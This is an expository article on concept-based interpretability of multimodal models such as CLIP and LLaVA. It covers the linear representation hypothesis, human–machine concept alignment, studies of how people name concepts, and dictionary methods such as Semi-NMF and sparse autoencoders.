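# Concept-based explanations of multimodal foundation models, and whether causal representation learning can recover interpretable concepts

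## Multimodal models and explanation by concepts

A concept-based explanation describes what a machine-learning model computes in terms people already use, such as "striped" or "red", rather than in pixels or single artificial neurons. Researchers first developed such explanations for image classifiers and now apply them to multimodal foundation models. These are large models that handle both images and text, and that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. But different sets of concepts can often describe the same model. Causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden causes behind raw data and to prove when recovery is possible, may offer a way to choose among them.

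### From images and sentences to vectors

A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vision transformer, which most multimodal models use for images, cuts an image's grid of pixel values into small square patches (commonly 14 by 14 pixels), turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, each patch's vector takes in information from the others, so a vector that at first represented some brown pixels may end up encoding that they belong to an ear. Sentences go through much the same process. Software splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The layers then mix information between these vectors.

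A network that turns an input into vectors in this way is called an encoder. The resulting vector is an embedding, though a vector at an inner layer is usually called an activation. It typically has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The useful information is mostly in how vectors relate to one another, which depends on the task the developers trained the model for.

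### CLIP

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each encoder ends in a linear projection (multiplication by a matrix) that maps its output into a shared space, so an image and a sentence become vectors of the same length.

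The model is trained to match images with their captions. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, it computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Of the N × N similarities, N belong to true pairs. For each image, the model converts the similarities with all the captions into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true caption. The same calculation is done for each caption over all the images, and training reduces the average of the two losses. This moves the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs further apart. With the batch of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, each step compares about a billion pairings.

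"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", which introduced CLIP, first tried the more obvious task of predicting the words of an image's caption, but dropped it because it was slow. The captioning model learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Replacing prediction with matching images to captions brought a further fourfold gain in speed.

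Once trained, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", embeds the captions, and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, this matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

### Large multimodal models

Unlike CLIP, which scores sentences but cannot write them, a large multimodal model (LMM) can generate text because it joins an image encoder to a language model. A small network called a connector converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input.

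LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from CLIP's image encoder and a language model called Vicuna, is a simple case. Its connector is a single matrix W. The encoder produces a grid of patch vectors Z, and the product H = WZ is a sequence of "visual tokens" with the same number of coordinates as word embeddings. The language model receives these along with the embedded words of the user's question. Training then uses the ordinary objective of language models, which is to predict the next token:

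p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(tokenᵢ | image, question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The loss is computed only on the text of the answer. Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages and kept the image encoder fixed in both. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image–caption pairs. They then trained W and the language model together, using 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises for the chatbot version.

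Other models divide the training differently. In the main model that Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues study in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024), the CLIP encoder and the language model both stay frozen, so training on captions changes only the connector. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen 2.5 VL train the image encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then train all three parts together on questions about images. The three-part design is still the usual one. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues use it for their own model in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), and list Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo among those with a LLaVA-style connector. They regard "native" models, which process image and text in one network without a separate encoder, as a more speculative alternative.

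The two designs pose somewhat different problems for explanation. CLIP outputs one vector for an image, and its prediction is a similarity. An LMM's prediction is a probability for the next word, and the model has a vector for every token at every layer, so a claim about its concepts has to specify where in the model they are.

### Directions, and the linear representation hypothesis

Take two pictures x and x′ that differ in one property only, and write φ(x) for the embedding of x. The difference φ(x′) − φ(x) is an arrow from one embedding to the other. If this arrow points the same way for every such pair, whatever else the pictures show, then the property has a direction in embedding space: there is one fixed vector v such that

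φ(x′) − φ(x) = αv

where the number α may vary from pair to pair. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, use this definition, which comes from work on language models.

The dot product of an embedding with a direction v gives a score for how much of the property is present. Adding a multiple of v to an activation should make the model behave as if there were more of it. CLIP uses such dot products to classify images with sentences. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out that the vector of "a photo of a cat" serves as a fixed set of weights that the user applies to every image.

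The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. Its best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, against two in 2022. Many of these assume the hypothesis to justify a method, although the evidence for it is uneven. A well-known set of word embeddings scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

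Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features that a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature not found to be a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. An experiment they report, on a network trained on records of the board game Othello, shows why the feature needs to be specified carefully. Linear classifiers on the network's activations could distinguish black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers had them distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The two descriptions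 carry the same information about the board if we know whose turn it is, but only the second matched the network's directions.

Sonthalia and colleagues ran the most systematic test on images, covering 46 image encoders and ten changes of concept, such as from two to three, clean to dirty, or dog to horse. Photographs that differ in only one property are very rare, so the researchers paired images with nearby embeddings and tested whether the directions from one embedding to the other were more similar across pairs than expected by chance. The directions were more similar than chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of image (only handwritten digits, or only raised fingers), but in only 52.2% of tests across kinds, where the direction for digits also had to fit fingers.

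Results varied widely around the average, both between concepts and between models. The change from dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of tests, and the change from dry to wet in 18.3%. For the step from two to three, an encoder trained on class labels failed in 8 of 12 pairings of image kinds, and a CLIP model failed in none. But passing the test only requires agreement above chance. For that CLIP model, the average cosine between arrows was 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind of image and 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds, well below the 1 that a single shared direction would give.

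Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, also found linear structure inside an LMM. They averaged the activations at the visual tokens of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA, and trained a linear classifier to predict which of the thousand ImageNet classes the picture belonged to. It did about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image encoders. Since a classifier shows only that the information is present, they also intervened by subtracting the mean activation of one class from that of another and adding the difference at the visual tokens. When they steered the model towards "pizza" on a picture of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic but kept the outdoor setting.

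The hypothesis is therefore a reasonable working assumption for many concepts, particularly within one kind of image, but a given concept may have no direction in a given model.

### Explaining by pixels and by concepts

Suppose a classifier assigns the label "dog" to a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The older way to explain this is a saliency map, which weights each pixel by how much the "dog" score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map might highlight the head and some of the grass. It shows which places mattered, but *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) objects that it doesn't show what the model detected there. At the head, it could be the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or a collar.

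An explanation by concepts would instead give a short list with amounts: a lot of "fur", some "floppy ears", some "lawn". A user would want to know about "lawn", because a classifier that relies on lawns will do badly with dogs on sofas. The list also lets a user ask questions that a map does not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" mattered to the prediction of a classifier that recognises doctors.

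The method behind that example started the field. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let a user define a concept with examples, such as pictures of striped things, and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's activations for those pictures from its activations for random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. TCAV, the test that uses this vector, measures the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" score. Later methods look for concepts automatically, but according to Parekh and colleagues, these had been limited to an older type of image classifier until their own work, which breaks down an LMM's activation for a word such as "Dog" into a small dictionary of learned concept vectors.

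Kim and colleagues also objected that users cannot choose the concept a saliency map tests, and that each map covers only one picture, so a user who wants to know how much ears matter for cats in general has to compare maps by eye. They cited a finding that networks with random weights can produce maps similar to those of the trained network, which is a problem for a method meant to show what the network learned in training.

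The methods so far explain a finished model, but a model can also be built to predict through concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores a fixed list of concepts for the photograph, such as "fur" and "floppy ears", and then computes the label from those scores alone, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Explanations added afterwards may misreport what the model computes, and Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, cite a proof that many such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Having to build a new model is a drawback for people who already have one that works well, and Kim and colleagues give this as their reason for explaining models as they are.

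Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, see the same divide between two research communities. Researchers in causal representation learning build interpretable models from the start, while most researchers working on foundation models build for performance and look for explanations later. They try to join the two approaches.

### A ball that varies in redness and size

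A small example shows the main difficulty. Suppose a collection contains pictures of one ball, always in the same place and under the same light, that differ only in the ball's redness and size. Each picture has a caption such as "a small dark red ball". Rajendran and colleagues use these two properties to illustrate what they call atomic concepts. Directions also have the best support in this setting, because there is only one kind of image.

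Write r for redness and s for size, and suppose that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with equal steps in a property moving the embedding by equal amounts. Then every embedding has the form

φ = c + r·u + s·v

where c is a constant vector, u the direction for redness and v the direction for size. "Redness" and "size" explain the embeddings completely. But now define two other quantities, p = r + s and q = r − s. The first is high for balls that are both large and red, and the second is high for balls that are red for their size. A little algebra gives

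φ = c + p·(u + v)/2 + q·(u − v)/2

For a ball with r = 3 and s = 1, the new values are p = 4 and q = 2, and both formulas give c + 3u + v. The formulas also agree for every other ball, so any prediction the model computes from the embedding is the same too. Both pairs therefore score the same on any measure of how well the concepts reproduce the model's activations or outputs. Moran and Aragam describe this problem in general terms, explaining that models with quite different hidden variables can fit the same data equally well.

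A person would readily choose redness and size, and the captions support that choice, but this is limited evidence because captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and the Othello network shows that a model's directions need not match the words people would pick first. Physical changes to the ball could provide another kind of evidence. For example, repainting it without changing its size changes r and leaves s fixed, but changes both p and q. If changes like repainting are possible, and if each acts on one true variable at a time, there is reason to prefer redness and size over p and q. Both conditions are assumptions about causes, and someone who could only inflate the ball and redden it in the same step would have reason to prefer p. This leaves open which set of concepts is right when two explain a model equally well, and whether causal assumptions can decide.

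## What a concept is, and when it is interpretable

Researchers use the word "concept" in at least four senses, so two people can agree that a model has the concept of redness and still disagree about what they would need to find inside it. The choice between the pair redness and size and the pair p and q therefore depends partly on which definition they use.

### Four definitions

The simplest way to define a concept is with a set of labelled examples, as TCAV does. "Striped" then means whatever the pictures with that label share and the other pictures lack. This requires no theory of the model or the world, but it does require trusting the labels. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) points out that labels usually come from existing datasets, where a familiar name may have a meaning the user does not share.

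Many researchers who study trained models instead define a concept as something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations or a vector from a learned dictionary. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also lists single neurons and parts of circuits among the things researchers call "features". This definition doesn't specify what produced the data, or even require the vector to mean anything to people. The usual reason to expect that it does is the linear representation hypothesis. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that developers of concept dictionaries aim for: there are more vectors than an activation has coordinates, the vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each activation needs only a few of them. None of these properties requires the vectors to make sense to people,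 so a dictionary could have all three and still consist mostly of vectors that nobody can interpret.

Rajendran and colleagues define a concept as a linear map together with a value. They assume that every data point x, such as an image, comes from a vector z in a hidden space through some function f, and that f never turns two different vectors into the same image. A concept is then a matrix A, and an image has the concept at value b if

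Az = b

For an atomic concept such as redness, A is a single vector a, and b is one number giving the intensity. "Small dark red object" combines two atomic concepts, so A has two rows and b has two numbers. Rajendran and colleagues claim only that concepts are linear in z, not that z is the true mechanism behind the data.

Causal representation learning usually goes further and treats a concept as a latent cause, a hidden variable that helped to produce the data. If a graphics program drew the images, its settings for shape and colour would be such variables. Researchers who use this definition must assume that the data have such causes and that it makes sense to speak of changing one of them, but they gain a right answer to compare a method's output with. Rajendran and colleagues object that researchers tend to equate these causes with the concepts people understand, and that there is no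 obvious reason the two should coincide.

### Four hard cases

Redness comes in degrees. Someone who labels examples with a plain yes or no has to decide about brick and orange, while a direction gives a score for every picture but no point at which red begins. Rajendran and colleagues handle blurred borders by supposing that whoever collects the pictures judges their redness with some random error. The pictures collected for redness b then have the distribution

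p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩)

where p is the distribution over all pictures, q the density of the error and ⟨a, z⟩ the dot product. If q is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a picture that is 2σ off the target gets in at about 14% of the rate of a picture exactly on it. (This formula is also the basis of a theorem about recovering concepts, which comes later.)

Redness is harder to treat as a latent cause, because the graphics program has a setting for it but a real apple does not. Marconato and colleagues argue that an apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people could not describe, while redness is a feature that human observers notice because it is useful to them. A colour-blind observer cannot see it, even though the wavelengths they fail to distinguish are among the causes of the image.

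"Dog" combines many properties. Labelled examples work well here because most people can sort dogs from other animals without being able to explain how. But the labels don't specify which shared property counts, so if most of the dogs are on lawns, "lawn" may become part of the concept. A single direction can also work, since the step from dog to horse was one of the most consistent that Sonthalia and colleagues measured, but it doesn't show which properties the concept includes. The linear map fits less well because Az = b has to hold at least roughly for every dog, so A can only include properties that have about the same value in all dogs. This leaves out size, colour and coat length. There is also no single causal variable to change, since turning a dog into a cat changes its ears, muzzle and gait together.

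Nobody can change a person's extraversion and leave everything else about them alone. Researchers can, however, give out questionnaires and select the texts or photographs of people with high scores. That is enough for a labelled set, a direction or a linear map, and Rajendran and colleagues note that selected data are much easier to get than data from interventions. Their example is hospitals that admit patients according to the severity of their condition. But selecting for a trait also selects for whatever accompanies it. If the extraverts in a sample happen to be young, the selected texts will also differ in the age of their writers. Extraversion could still count as a latent cause, because Joshi and colleagues say that researchers consider such variables causal when people can imagine intervening on them. This is a weak test for extraversion, since one psychologist may imagine making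 a person more talkative and another may imagine making them more energetic.

Finally, a model may rely on a regularity for which people have no word, such as some statistical property of textures. People cannot label it because they don't know which pictures show it. The linear map has the same practical problem, because someone has to filter the data by the concept. A direction in the model or a latent cause can represent the regularity even if nobody has noticed it. The lack of a word may be temporary. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of mobile phones, a concept that nobody had a hundred years ago.

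None of the definitions handles all four cases. More importantly for explanation, a concept can satisfy any of these definitions and a given user may still not understand it.

### Alignment between two vocabularies

Marconato and colleagues treat interpretability as a relation between a model's variables and a particular person's concepts. For example, a doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", but the patient wouldn't understand it.

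In their framework, a machine and a person observe the same input X, such as a photograph, which is produced by hidden factors G. The machine turns X into internal variables. The explanation uses a set of variables Z, which are either some of these internal variables or variables that a separate method extracts from them. The person turns X into their own concepts H, such as colour and shape. H can differ from G, as it does for the colour-blind observer. Names refer to the concepts in H, and a person understands their own H by definition, so whether Z is interpretable depends on how it relates to H.

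To see when a name can pass from one to the other, imagine that the person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's variables. They turn the knob for size and watch the display. If one variable responds in a way they can follow, they call it "size". Marconato and colleagues define alignment as the condition under which this works. In the simplest case, where turning one knob leaves the others in place, each machine variable must have the form

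Z_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) picks out one human concept for variable j, N_j is independent noise, and μ_j is some function. Each human concept needs at least one variable, and there are two further conditions:

- **No mixing.** As long as the chosen concept stays fixed, forcing the other factors to change has no effect on Z_j.
- **Monotonicity.** Averaged over the noise, Z_j always rises when the concept rises, or always falls.

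In the ball example, the variables for redness and size pass the alignment test, but p = r + s fails because it changes with both. The result depends on the person, though. For someone who had always thought in terms of p and q, redness and size would be the mixtures. Alignment can therefore show which concepts suit a given user, but not which ones the model uses. Marconato and colleagues treat the second question, faithfulness, separately.

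They prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement, a common goal in representation learning, which means that each variable encodes information about at most one factor. Monotonicity is an additional requirement. To see why it matters, suppose that balls come in sizes 1 to 5 and that a machine variable equals (s − 3)², where s is the size, whatever the colour. The variable is disentangled, since it depends on size alone. A person who tries sizes 3, 4 and 5 sees the values 0, 1 and 4, and reasonably names the variable "size". But its value is also 4 for a ball of size 1, so the person will take the smallest ball for one of the largest. A disentangled variable could even put the sizes in an arbitrary order, and then the person would find no rule they could follow, however much they varied it.

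Interpretability requires disentanglement only in a weakened form. A model might represent an object's position by distance and angle, while a person thinks in terms of left–right and up–down. Each of the model's variables then mixes two human concepts, but the pair as a whole is easy to understand. Marconato and colleagues allow such mixing within a block of related concepts, provided the person can anticipate how the block will respond. A block of "nose shape" and "sky colour" would not qualify. Which mixtures people can follow is a psychological question that they leave to user studies.

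Human concepts can also be causally linked. Heating metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this would not accept a machine's variable as "temperature" if changing it had no corresponding effect on the machine's variable for colour.

Marconato and colleagues do not require perfect alignment either. People can communicate with slightly different meanings, and an explanation of why an apple is ripe needs a variable that behaves well for red, though not necessarily for blue. A tired or overloaded reader can also misunderstand concepts that align perfectly. The main practical benefit of alignment is that naming the variables takes fewer labelled examples. With ten yes-or-no concepts, matching a person's vocabulary to an unaligned set of variables might take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples, whereas for an aligned set the number grows only in proportion to the number of concepts.

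The framework's weak point is that it relies on knobs, which do not always exist. A graphics program has them, but there are none for extraversion, and a set of labelled photographs only lets the user select cases, not adjust them. There is also no knob for a regularity that the person has never noticed.

### What can be found depends on the available interactions

Joshi and colleagues start from this limitation. Two iron filings, one magnetised and the other not, look, weigh and feel the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. In the same way, they argue, what an interpreter can learn about a model depends on the interactions available. They borrow the word "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that an object makes possible for a particular agent. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts that a researcher has, the variables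 recovered from those texts will not represent the two separately. Similarly, a smaller ball would have revealed a difference to the person who tried only sizes 3 to 5.

Joshi and colleagues therefore read the latent-cause definition more modestly. When a theorem says that a method recovers the "true" variables, they treat these as reference variables, used to state which distinctions the available data and interventions allow. Two representations that behave identically under every available interaction count as equivalent, much as two coordinate systems can describe the same geometry. Their claim concerns what an observer can recover and leaves open what exists, so they need not deny that the magnetised filing was already magnetised before anyone brought a magnet.

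The two views differ on how to name a recovered variable. Marconato and colleagues require the name to come from the vocabulary of the person who will read the explanation. Two readers may properly use different names, and if a reader has no matching concept, the variable is uninterpretable to them however much the model relies on it. Joshi and colleagues treat a name as provisional, because it holds only for the interactions that someone has tried, and a new interaction may show that the name covers two things. They would allow a new word where no existing one fits, and they are wary of projecting the nearest human concept onto a structure that may be quite alien. People have read meaning into arbitrary clusters in this way in topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents by the words they contain.

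Turning a knob is itself an interaction, so the views are mostly compatible. They differ mainly over regularities that have no word yet. Allowing new words for them seems right, because otherwise an explanation would have to leave out some of what a model does. But a new word is useful only if several people can learn to apply it to the same thing.

### Do people agree on names?

Automatic naming hides which concepts have no English name. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a linear classifier learns to recognise, from CLIP embeddings, which images belong to a discovered concept. The program then applies the classifier to the embeddings of 20,000 common English words and names the concept after the word with the highest score. Some word always has the highest score, so every concept gets a name. Studies with people can avoid this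 by letting participants decline to name a concept. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 participants named groups of images in one or two words or wrote "no pattern".

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether people choose similar names for the same feature, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed people nine images on which it was highly active, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture that maximised it. Some participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence, while others clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to appear. The analysis covered 377 people. For about 300 features per model, they measured agreement as the average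 cosine similarity between embeddings of different people's descriptions.

Median agreement, measured as cosine similarity, was 0.49 and 0.52 for the two models trained on class labels, and between 0.43 and 0.46 for the four foundation models, with CLIP at 0.44. A cosine of 0.44 does not mean that people agreed 44% of the time, so the comparison between models is more informative than the individual values. The foundation models did worse on every measure except confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, although their descriptions of its features agreed least. They were also confident in some names that fitted the images badly, so confidence is poor evidence that a name is right.

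Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have "superhuman" features, which help with the task but which people can't readily understand. Low agreement alone cannot establish this, since the autoencoder may have failed to isolate a clean feature, or the feature may have been spread over too much of the image to describe. The second explanation has some support, because agreement across the six models was higher for features active in small, confined regions. A concept's generality may matter too. In *CFM* (2026), which describes a vision model with language-aligned concepts, annotators found general concepts less consistent than specific ones, because the general ones were active on more varied images.

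People also differ in which concepts they would use. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 participants organised the same collection of images and drew maps of the concepts they found, with an average of ten concepts per map. About 60% of all concepts appeared on only one person's map, and none appeared on all 20. For the median participant, CLIP's similarity scores tracked the person's own sorting at least moderately for only a fifth of their concepts, though they did so for 15 of the 24 most popular concepts. Participants chose what to look for, so part of the variation reflects different interests rather than different names for the same thing. Even so, the study supports Marconato and colleagues' decision to define alignment for one person at a time, because a fixed list of concepts would have missed much of what these participants cared about.

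A detailed name does not guarantee an accurate concept either. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants wrote labels for concepts of varying quality. Labels for precise concepts contained the most information about actions and relations. But labels for concepts that merely generalised did not differ in this respect from labels for concepts that misrepresented an action or a relation, so a reader could not have used the labels' level of detail to tell these two kinds of concept apart.

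Because such studies are slow, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted an automatic test from research on language models. A language model receives captions for small patches of five images, along with the feature's activation on each patch, and names what the feature responds to. A language model then uses this name to predict the activations on ten more images, five where the feature is highly active and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The standard measures of dictionary quality, including sparsity and how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, did not correlate with this score or with one another, so developers cannot rely on them to find features that people could name.

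Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic scores of this kind can be high even for random structure, and they treat a good score as evidence only of an association. It shows that the name predicts when the feature is active on the test images. If those images included no small balls, the variable (s − 3)² could still score well under the name "size".

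## Extracting a dictionary of concepts from a multimodal model

To test a concept with TCAV, a user has to think of it first and then collect pictures of it. This works for a question about stripes and zebras, but nobody can list in advance everything a large multimodal model represents. Most methods for these models therefore first look for a dictionary, a set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the model's activations, and interpret each vector afterwards.

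### Dictionaries made of words

CLIP allows a shortcut. Because sentences and images share a space, the embeddings of words can serve as the dictionary. SpLiCE, the method introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), starts from a fixed vocabulary and uses the CLIP text embeddings of its words as the columns of a matrix D. For an image with embedding a, it finds the weights c that minimise

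‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of word vectors is from the image's embedding. The second is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It penalizes nonzero weights, so most weights end up at zero and the explanation is a short list of words. TextSpan, from about the same time, also breaks down CLIP's image representations into text representations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE as mainly a tool for interpretation, since it leaves CLIP unchanged and trains no classifier on the weights.

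Every vector in SpLiCE's dictionary already has a name, but its explanations cannot include a concept that is missing from the vocabulary. The method also needs a space that images and words share, and the inner layers of an LMM have no ready-made list of word vectors of this kind. For those layers, researchers learn the dictionary from the activations.

### A separate dictionary for each word

Parekh and colleagues learn a separate small dictionary for each word they want to study. For "dog", their method, CoX-LMM, runs the model on captioned photographs and keeps those for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word. For each photograph it keeps, it records one activation, at a chosen layer, from the position where the model first produces "dog". That activation already contains information from the visual tokens, so it can reflect what sort of dog the picture shows.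 The activations become the columns of a matrix Z, which for "dog" has 3,693 columns of 4,096 entries each.

The second step approximates Z by a product of two smaller matrices:

Z ≈ UV

Each of the K columns of U is a concept vector. Each column of V corresponds to one photograph and lists how much of each concept it contains. Many choices of U and V are possible, and the established methods differ in how they restrict them. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular. K-means assigns each photograph to exactly one concept. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so it can only add concepts, not subtract them. NMF has a reputation for giving the most interpretable results.

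But NMF cannot work here. Sums and products of non-negative numbers are never negative, and an LMM's activations have negative entries. Parekh and colleagues therefore use Semi-NMF, which keeps the restriction on the weights and drops it for the concept vectors:

minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with V ≥ 0 and ‖u_k‖ ≤ 1 for every concept vector u_k

The penalty is the same as in SpLiCE and reflects the expectation that any one photograph contains only a few of the concepts. Without the limit on the length of u_k, the method could double every concept vector and halve every weight, which would reduce the penalty and leave the product unchanged.

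A case with two coordinates shows what the penalty does. Suppose an activation is z = (2, −1) and the concept vectors are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, −1). Ordinary NMF could not use u₂ at all, and the closest it could get to z is (2, 0). Semi-NMF without a penalty gives the weights 2 and 1, because 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, −1) = (2, −1). With λ = 1, it has to minimise

(2 − v₁)² + (1 − v₂)² + v₁ + v₂

Setting both derivatives to zero gives v₁ = 1.5 and v₂ = 0.5. The reconstruction is now (1.5, −0.5), which is slightly wrong, but the total being minimized falls from 3 to 2.5. The penalty has reduced each weight by 0.5, and it would have set any weight below 0.5 to zero. It therefore produces shorter lists of concepts but understates the weights of those that remain.

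The third step is to interpret the concept vectors. For each one, CoX-LMM shows the five photographs with the largest weights. It also multiplies the vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens, excluding fragments and words like "the", are the concept's words. For "dog", the concepts included hot dogs, black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running and playing, herds, and dogs together with cats.

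To explain a new photograph, the method keeps U fixed and solves only for the weights. One test picture of a dog had high weights for long hair, small or puppy-like dogs, and black and white colouring.

### How well the concepts fit

The main experiments used DePALM, the captioning model with a frozen encoder (CLIP's ViT-L/14) and a frozen language model (OPT-6.7B). Its connector compresses each image into ten visual tokens. The photographs and captions came from the COCO dataset. Parekh and colleagues learned 20 concepts from the last layer before the unembedding for each of eight words (dog, bus, train, cat, bear, baby, car and cake). They chose 20 because it was about the smallest number that halved the reconstruction error.

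They scored the result in two ways. CLIPScore uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well a new photograph matches the words of its most active concept. Overlap is the average share of words that one concept has in common with another. It should be low, since 20 concepts with the same words would be no better than one. They compared Semi-NMF with PCA, K-means and a "simple" baseline that uses the longest activation vectors in Z as its dictionary and assigns each photograph to the nearest one.

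| Method | CLIPScore, "dog" | CLIPScore, 30 further nouns | Overlap, "dog" | Overlap, 30 further nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.516 | – | – |
| Simple | 0.546 | 0.626 | 0.371 | 0.443 |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.501 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.631 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| Human captions | 0.783 | 0.763 | – | – |

Semi-NMF and K-means have similar CLIPScores. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the eight words, "cat" and "cake", and K-means did better for "cake". But Semi-NMF is the only method that does reasonably well on both CLIPScore and overlap between concepts. PCA's concepts hardly overlap, but their words often fit the photographs little better than random ones. K-means and the simple baseline find words that fit, but repeat them across concepts.

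To test whether the scores were high because CLIP both encodes the images and is used to score the result, Parekh and colleagues replaced the encoder with one trained on ImageNet's class labels and, separately, with one trained to fill in missing parts of images. The scores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602, so CLIP's double role does not explain the high scores. LLaVA, whose language model was also trained on images, gave broadly similar results, with a CLIPScore of 0.595 and an overlap of 0.149 for "dog".

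Some concepts can cover two things even when the average result is good. For four of the "dog" concepts, Parekh and colleagues labelled the test photographs, about 160, by hand and looked at those where the concept reached at least half its maximum. All of these photographs matched the label for "hot dog", as did 93% for "black dog" and 76% for "brown dog". Only 50% matched for "bulldog", because the concept was also active for stuffed toys. A careful reader could have noticed this from the five example photographs, which included toy dogs.

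The two ways of reading a concept can also give different results. In roughly the first 20 of the language model's 32 layers, the concepts' words fit their photographs no better than random words, although the photographs still formed sensible groups. The unembedding matrix is designed for the last layer, so at earlier layers it may not produce the right words for a concept even when the concept is present.

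Parekh and colleagues stress a more basic limit, which is that CoX-LMM describes the model's representations but does not by itself explain its outputs. If the "black" concept is active when the model writes "dog", the dictionary does not show whether the model uses that concept in the rest of the caption or ignores it. The model also wrote "dog" for every photograph in Z, so the concepts show how it distinguishes between dogs but not why it wrote "dog" instead of "cat". Parekh and colleagues suggest adding an existing method for estimating how much each concept matters to a prediction.

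### Sparse autoencoders

CoX-LMM needs a new dictionary for every word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a single, much larger dictionary for everything that passes through a layer. The dictionary is large because a single coordinate of an activation often responds to unrelated things. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a neuron in CLIP that is active for both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates, so their directions must overlap. A dictionary with more vectors than coordinates could give each concept its own vector.

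An SAE has two parts. For an activation x, the encoder computes a list of weights a, and the decoder turns the weights back into an approximation of x:

a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec a + b

Here b is a learned offset. Multiplying by W_enc gives a score to every unit, or dictionary entry. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that unit's vector, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², without using any labels or names.

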